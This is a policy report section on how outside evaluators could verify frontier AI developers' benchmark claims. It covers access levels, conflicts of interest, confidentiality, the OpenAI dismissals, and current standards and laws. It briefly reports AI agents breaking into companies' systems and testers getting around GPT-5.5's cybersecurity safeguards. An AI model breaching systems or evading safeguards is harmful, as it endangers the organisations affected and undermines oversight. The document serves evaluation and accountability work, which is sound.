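Outsiders seem to have had very little access to the records that matter most for benchmark claims. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed public accounts of outside evaluations and found no leading company that had told evaluators more about its training data than basic facts, such as which topics it had excluded. Evaluators need more than a list of topics to calculate how much the training data overlaps with the test data.

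Companies have been more open about their internal tests. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that discusses whether Anthropic's models could automate AI research. The report relied on internal test suites and monitoring that the public could not see. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark every conclusion that depends on evidence readers can't see.

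METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Each company also shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR was assessing risks inside the companies, not checking their benchmark scores, but the exercise suggests that competitors can share sensitive material with the same evaluator.

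A company can also vouch for its records instead of letting the evaluator check them. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once gave METR a statement that OpenAI's internal results did not contradict METR's findings. The company has something to lose if such a statement proves false, but the evaluator still has not seen the records.

A proper inspection of a benchmark claim might have three steps. The evaluator would first send the test questions to a search tool inside the company that reports how many appear in the training data without revealing the rest of that data. It would then ask for a list of every run on the benchmark, with dates, versions and settings. Finally, it would compare this list with the company's records of computing use. If the list had 12 runs but the records had 40 jobs of the same kind, the company would have to explain the other 28.

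The last step matters because a company could otherwise hand over an incomplete list. Even so, the evaluator might miss a contractor's run on rented computers.

### The conditions of a credible check

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators that includes SecureBio, has written a standard for outside evaluations called AEF-1. Charnock and colleagues describe its requirements as minimum operating conditions, including enough technical access to test whatever the evaluator claims to assess. SecureBio helped write the standard and explains how it follows it:

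| Condition | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|
| Access | Tests a version as close as possible to the one the company will release, asks for another without safety filters, and states whether its access was sufficient |
| Funding | Sometimes asks companies to cover costs and sometimes accepts nothing, discloses which, and never lets payment depend on the results |
| Control of analysis | Chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions, though the developer sees the report before publication |
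| Redaction | Removes dangerous details and protected intellectual property, and states whether this affects the conclusions |

Under SecureBio's rules, a developer can't remove a result for being unfavourable. But a company might claim that the exception for intellectual property covers its harness or token budget, even though readers need both to interpret a score. SecureBio's statement about the effect of redactions would at least warn those readers.

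SecureBio also publishes its own report alongside the company's, so if the company quotes a sentence out of context, readers can find the rest. However, this account comes from SecureBio itself, and self-reported compliance was a weak point of the medical checklists, so someone would need to check the evaluators too. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees financial auditors in the United States, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

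An evaluator should also be free to reach no conclusion. Apollo examined a version of Claude Opus 4.6 and declined to give a formal assessment. Declining is more useful to readers than offering reassurance based on a test the evaluator doesn't trust.

### Access levels and assurance levels

Two proposals from January 2026 grade outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues grade what the evaluator receives:

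| Access level | The model | Training data | The company's own tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers and reasoning, with safety filters on or off | Topics included and excluded | Statements about the results | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Also train it further and see how likely it considered each word | Same as AL1 | Detailed description of the methods | At least 20 working days |
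| AL3 | Also examine and change its internal workings | Detailed breakdown of the contents and how the company chose them | Full reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days |

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how confident readers can be in an auditor's conclusions. At AAL-1, the lowest, the auditor still relies heavily on information from the company. At AAL-2, the auditor uses more non-public evidence, relies less on the company's word and examines the company as a whole. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception serious enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for leading models generally and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies, but they do not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet.

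The numbers on the two scales don't correspond. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, whereas Charnock and colleagues place the state of the art at AL2. More access also doesn't guarantee more assurance, because an evaluator with full AL3 access might be too rushed to use it or might accept the company's documents without checking them.

Both groups were thinking mainly about safety, and checking a benchmark claim requires a different mix of information and model access. Examining a model's internal workings would do little to show whether a company had published the best of ten runs. To check for contamination and selection, an evaluator needs the kind of information in AL3 but could manage with AL1 access to the model. Charnock and colleagues allow for this by letting a company offer different levels for different kinds of access. They also list controlled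 searches of the training data among the fullest forms of disclosure. But even AL3 does not specifically require a list of every run, which an evaluator would need to rule out selection.

*Frontier AI Auditing* accompanied the launch of AVERI, which a former OpenAI policy chief founded, according to Fortune (2026). Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo and Epoch AI. They have the relevant expertise, but some of their employers would also gain work if companies adopted the proposal.

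### Payment, confidentiality and time

An evaluator paid by a developer has a reason not to upset that developer. METR discloses in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, but does accept access and tokens from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. This creates a much weaker conflict of interest than a fee would, but not a trivial one, because a company that disliked a report could refuse early access the next time. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports and labels 12 of them partnerships. The other three, done without company involvement, all concern DeepSeek or Qwen models, which anyone can download.

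Developers could instead pay into a shared fund. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, provide the first money. A company could then no longer punish an evaluator by withholding a fee. But the companies would still control the money if the Forum chose the evaluators, so a separate board would need to choose them. Brundage and colleagues recommend other safeguards, including standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

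Confidentiality terms can limit an evaluator even when the developer doesn't pay it. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR understood informally that they would look only for confidential information, and it reports that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Epoch AI worked under tighter terms on FrontierMath and needed OpenAI's permission even to disclose who had paid for the benchmark.

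Companies have good reasons to protect trade secrets, and evaluators would learn less without some confidentiality. A fairer contract would let the company remove specified technical details but not the evaluator's conclusions, and would require the evaluator to disclose how much the company had removed.

Evaluators also need enough time with a model. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to estimate a model's time horizon, so it could not reliably finish its standard procedure in that period. With so little time, evaluators can use existing tests but can rarely build new ones or repeat a run that went wrong.

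With a longer window, the model may also change while evaluators are testing it. The UK institute's experts found a way around GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards after six hours of work, and OpenAI then updated the safeguards. But the institute could not verify the final safeguards because the version it received had a configuration error. Evaluators can reduce this problem by starting early and rerunning a small set of tests on the released model.

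### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute in October 2026 raised the question of what a developer's staff may tell an evaluator. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, citing a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

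The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't judge between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Both could be partly right, because a company can enforce a real confidentiality rule and still make other employees afraid to speak to evaluators. That fear would matter most when evaluators inspect records, because they need employees to explain what the records mean and what is missing from them.

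Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint a liaison to manage communication with evaluators. A liaison would make the rules clearer but give the company more control over what evaluators hear. A written agreement on what staff may discuss, signed before the evaluation starts, would protect both sides better.

### Outside runs of every headline benchmark

One simple reform would let developers announce a benchmark score only if a third party had produced it. This would have prevented several of the disputed announcements. An outside evaluator would have had little reason to allow 64 attempts for Grok 3 but only one for its rival, or to compare GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor in different harnesses. Third-party testing can also be quick. ARC Prize tested Astra before its release and published the results on launch day.

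But a rule that covered every headline score would be hard to follow. METR has limited capacity, and as of May 2026 it had no time horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. Demand for outside evaluation will probably grow, because six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Developers also may not want to share the internal tests behind some of the scores they report.

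Third parties also make mistakes. In March 2026, METR corrected a calculation error that had affected its time horizons. An evaluator may also choose an unsuitable harness or too small a budget. If only outside scores counted, developers would have no way to publish evidence that those scores were too low. A third-party score on a public benchmark would also still reflect anything the model had memorized.

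Random checks would achieve much of the same benefit at a lower cost. Suppose a company announces 20 scores, four of which would not hold up in a rerun. If an evaluator chose five of the 20 at random, the chance of including at least one of the four would be

1 − C(16, 5) / C(20, 5) ≈ 72%

The company would not know in advance which scores the evaluator would rerun, so it would have a reason to be careful with all of them. It could still publish its own results on launch day, labeled as first-party, and add the outside scores when they were ready. The evaluator would have to choose the sample itself and publish every result, including those that confirmed the company's score. Otherwise, the reruns could be as selective as the original announcement.

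## What current standards and laws require

No law requires a developer to let anyone rerun the tests behind its headline scores. Most rules that mention evaluations concern dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The documents that cover ordinary benchmarks are voluntary guidelines.

### Guidance on running benchmarks

In January 2026, NIST released NIST AI 800-2, a draft set of practices for choosing automated benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as voluntary and addresses them to developers, outside evaluators and organisations that deploy AI. Public comment closed on March 31, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

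The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on this draft in its July 2026 guidance for third-party evaluators. The guidance tells them to consider training-data contamination when they choose a benchmark and to cut off internet access unless the test needs it. It does not tell them to ask the developer how much the training data overlaps with the benchmark.

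Its advice on elicitation is more thorough. Evaluators should record discarded settings, along with the reason for each change and its effect on the score. They should also record which company's servers ran the model, because the same model can perform differently on different services.

On selection, the guidance recommends keeping full logs and labelling each run as debugging, development or final. An auditor with those logs could count the scored runs in minutes, but the guidance does not recommend publishing the logs. Its glossary describes preregistration as best practice, though no step in the main text mentions it.

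Under the guidance, evaluators should also compare early results with the developer's scores and investigate large gaps. The comparison is mainly meant to catch a badly configured copy of the model, but it could also expose an inflated score.

Agent benchmarks are officially out of scope, although the International Network says many of its practices apply to them. The exclusion covers much of what companies now announce, including scores on SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench.

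A newer NIST draft, SP 2400-801, covers claims about uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with, say, an internet search. Measuring uplift requires human participants, unlike a benchmark score, which needs only the model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened the draft for comment on November 24, with a deadline of February 22. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.)

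### A template for model reports

The US guidance that comes closest to a developer's own announcement is another draft, NIST AI 300-1. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, set out the fields that a public document about a model should contain. Their default version treats the information behind a benchmark score as follows:

| Information | Status |
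|---|---|
| Version number of the document itself | Required |
| Datasets used in training | Recommended |
| Evaluation methods | Recommended |
| Results, particularly on established benchmarks | Recommended |
| Uncertainty and reproducibility of the results | Optional |
| Evaluation by third parties | Optional |
| Train-test overlap, number of attempts, discarded runs | No field |

A developer could follow the template completely and still publish the best of ten runs without mentioning the other nine. The draft also defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, and leaves whole systems to future work on the grounds that documentation at that level is less mature. The harness therefore has no field of its own, though a developer could describe it under evaluation methods.

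The required version number is useful because developers have to change it whenever they revise the document, even to fix an error in a report on an unchanged model. If OpenAI had published its GPT-6 Astra scores in such a document, each edit it made would have needed a new version number.

NIST plans to submit the finished text to the American committee that works on international AI standards, which may change it or decline to take it up. The word "shall" in the draft creates no legal duty, so a developer that omits a required field only loses the right to say that its document conforms.

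### The European Union

The EU's AI Act legally requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to keep technical documentation that includes their testing process and evaluation results, including ordinary benchmark scores, and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Many open-source models are exempt. The public has no right to see this documentation, so it doesn't help someone reading a launch announcement.

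Developers, including open-source ones, must publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template covers the main datasets, the most heavily scraped websites and the latest date of data collection. That date can rule out some contamination, since a model can't have trained on questions written after it. The list of websites is much less useful. If it includes GitHub, for example, a reader still can't tell whether the developer removed the SWE-bench fixes.

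Companies can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, those that could pose what the Act calls systemic risks. Companies that have signed the chapter send the AI Office a report on each of these models, explaining how they ran and scored the relevant evaluations and how they elicited the model's performance. The report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that the company can't pick only the flattering ones.

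The code also calls for outside evaluators to take part, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The International Network notes that an appendix requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result is not an artefact of the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (someone who repeats the test gets the same result).

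These requirements would resolve many of the questions about a headline score, but they apply to tests of serious risks, and the full report goes to the regulator, while the public gets at most a summary. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined when it came out in July 2025. A company that does not sign still has to comply with the Act in some other way.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

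### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a report with each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, if any did.

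SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law defines such a risk by its possible consequences, such as more than 50 deaths from a single incident. It could therefore cover a misleading score on a virology test if the company used the score as evidence that its model was safe, but it would not cover a misleading score on FrontierMath or ARC-AGI-3.

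Another Californian law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover the data's sources and types, when it was collected, and any use of synthetic (computer-generated) data. The law applies to far more companies than SB 53 but does not require them to compare their training data with test questions. It sets no penalty, so enforcement would have to rely on other laws, such as California's general ban on unfair business practices.

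New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to bring it close to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. This act, too, is about safety and does not regulate scores on mathematics or coding tests.

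### The White House accord

Congress has passed no comparable law. The main federal initiative is an accord that President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) lists its four layers as controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, and says federal legislation may follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical, summarizing the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

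Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire their outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. None of the reported terms covers the accuracy of published scores. An auditor who examines how a company tests its models might still find a discarded run or a mislabelled harness, but readers would learn about it only if the auditor published the finding.

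The government has also finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, weeks after AI agents broke into companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). This is also a safety evaluation. NIST's program of tests on withheld data is closer to an ordinary benchmark, but it will start with models that handle both images and text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*).

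### Ordinary benchmark claims

None of these rules requires a company to explain a coding or mathematics score in a launch announcement. The EU's technical documentation covers such scores, but only the company and the regulator have access to it. The training-data summaries are public, but they describe the model's data in general terms and do not have to mention any benchmark.

Advertising law applies to announcements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive claims about products, and in 2025 the agency used it against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing had found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose text.

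Most disputed benchmark scores would be harder for the FTC to challenge than Workado's figure, which was wrong for the use it advertised. OpenAI's 25% for o3 on FrontierMath, for example, was probably right for the system it tested, so the FTC would have to show that leaving out the test conditions misled customers about something that mattered to them. Advertising law is also enforced after a claim has been made, and it does not specifically require a company to disclose its token budget or number of attempts.

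### Reasons to withhold details

Any rule that did require these disclosures would need exceptions, because some details are dangerous to publish. A test of whether a model can help make a weapon may contain questions with correct answers that amount to instructions for making one. A full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help others do the same.

Test security is a separate reason to withhold test questions. Published questions can contaminate training data directly, and developers can also use them to generate similar questions to train on. For that reason, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI safety institute, argues that evaluators have to withhold a large part of the test to reduce the risk substantially. Evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold.

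NIST suggests that benchmark developers provide written solutions only on request, and that evaluators share transcripts or at least their test configurations and review processes. Outsiders could then look for cheating without anyone having to post an answer key online. If the questions were also secret, evaluators would need to edit the transcripts before sharing them.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets, such as the contents of their training data or the design of a harness. This interest is legitimate, but companies can easily use it to justify withholding too much. A rival learns almost nothing useful from knowing that a model had five attempts per task and a budget of 10 million tokens, and disclosing this for a mathematics test poses no hazard.

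SB 53 handles such exceptions sensibly. It lets a developer remove details from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must then describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing, and an investigator can ask for it later. The STREAM checklist goes further by requiring an independent party to see the withheld details.

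### Canadian advice and the industry's tiers

Canada's ISED and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, both divide information by who should see it, but their defaults are opposite. ISED advises publishing as much as possible and justifying any exceptions. The Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends sharing information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so won't cause harm. The Forum's approach is easier to defend for biology, the only field its document covers, than it would be for software or mathematics.

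At a minimum, ISED wants evaluators to disclose a test's purpose and method, the model and its settings, the limitations (including statistical uncertainty) and any conflicts of interest. Evaluators can share more sensitive details with trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer may need the full findings to fix weaknesses.

The Frontier Model Forum sorts the information itself into three tiers:

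| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | Methods and results for public benchmarks, a harmless sample question, the study's limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Detailed methods for sensitive tests, harnesses and extra training that improved the model's performance |
| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer | Specific weaknesses, private test sets, training data that improved a biology score |

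Suppose a company reports that its model scored 83% on a private test of 100 biology questions. Under the Canadian advice, a reader would also see a 95% confidence interval, which ISED calculates as 74% to 89% for a score like this. If a rival scored 87%, the reader would know that the gap could easily be due to chance. The reader would also learn the model's settings, the evaluator's ties to the company, and how the evaluator created and validated the questions. The questions might stay secret, perhaps with a few invented examples in their place.

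Under the Forum's tiers, the same reader would get the score, a general description of the method, human results if people took part, and a sample question with any dangerous details removed. The company would also explain how it calculated the score and mention limitations such as low statistical power. But the reader would probably not see the harness, and could not find out whether the company had trained the model on material chosen to raise this score.

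That last omission matters because training on similar tasks can add ten points or more, as the experiments on semantic duplicates found. The Frontier Model Forum makes a fair point that a list of virology papers that improve a model's performance could help someone build a dangerous model. But stating only that the company had trained on such material would not carry the same risk. The Canadian advice also leaves training data off its minimum list. It recommends a score on withheld questions, which would expose leaked items but not the effect of training on similar ones.

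Many experts wanted companies to publish their elicitation methods, but there was not enough consensus for the Forum to put these in the first tier. As a compromise, a company may disclose general techniques, such as giving the model tools, or the number of hours it spent improving performance. The tiers are also unclear about harnesses, which are part of the method. They call for full publication of the methods for public benchmarks, yet place harnesses in the second tier.

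Some experts argued for more openness when a company claims its model *cannot* do something dangerous. Outsiders need the details to check whether the company tried hard enough, and a model that really lacks the ability gives an attacker little to exploit. If the test shows that a model is dangerous, the case for publishing only the overall level of risk is stronger. The Forum also suggests companies can share details of a weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

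Neither document requires an evaluator to say how many runs or settings it discarded. The omission is hard to justify, because a number such as "12 runs" reveals no hazardous content, test questions or trade secrets.

### The rules compared

Four features would make selective reporting harder: a commitment made before anyone sees the results, a public record, a comparison by an outsider, and a consequence for breaking the rule. Several rules have one or two of these, usually only for safety tests. None works like the medical journals' registration requirement, which had the strongest supporting evidence and made publication depend on an advance commitment.

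| Rule | Commitment before results | Public record | Outside comparison | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Evaluators define their objectives first | Advice on reporting only | Not required | None |
| NIST AI 300-1 (draft) | No | Yes, with version numbers | Optional | Loss of the right to claim conformity |
| International Network's guidance | Objectives first; preregistration only in the glossary | No: evaluators keep logs | Check against the developer's scores | None |
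| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Safety framework, but no fixed plan for each score | Summary at most | Usually, for serious risks | Fines for breaching the AI Act |
| EU training-data summary | No | Yes | No | Fines under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish how they will assess catastrophic risks | Yes, for safety | Disclosed if it took place | Up to $1 million per violation |
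| California's AB 2013 | No | Yes, for training data | No | No penalty of its own |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Published safety plan | Yes, for safety | Not required for benchmark scores | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Standards for internal controls due in January 2027 | None announced for scores | Outside auditors, for safety controls | "Morally binding" only |
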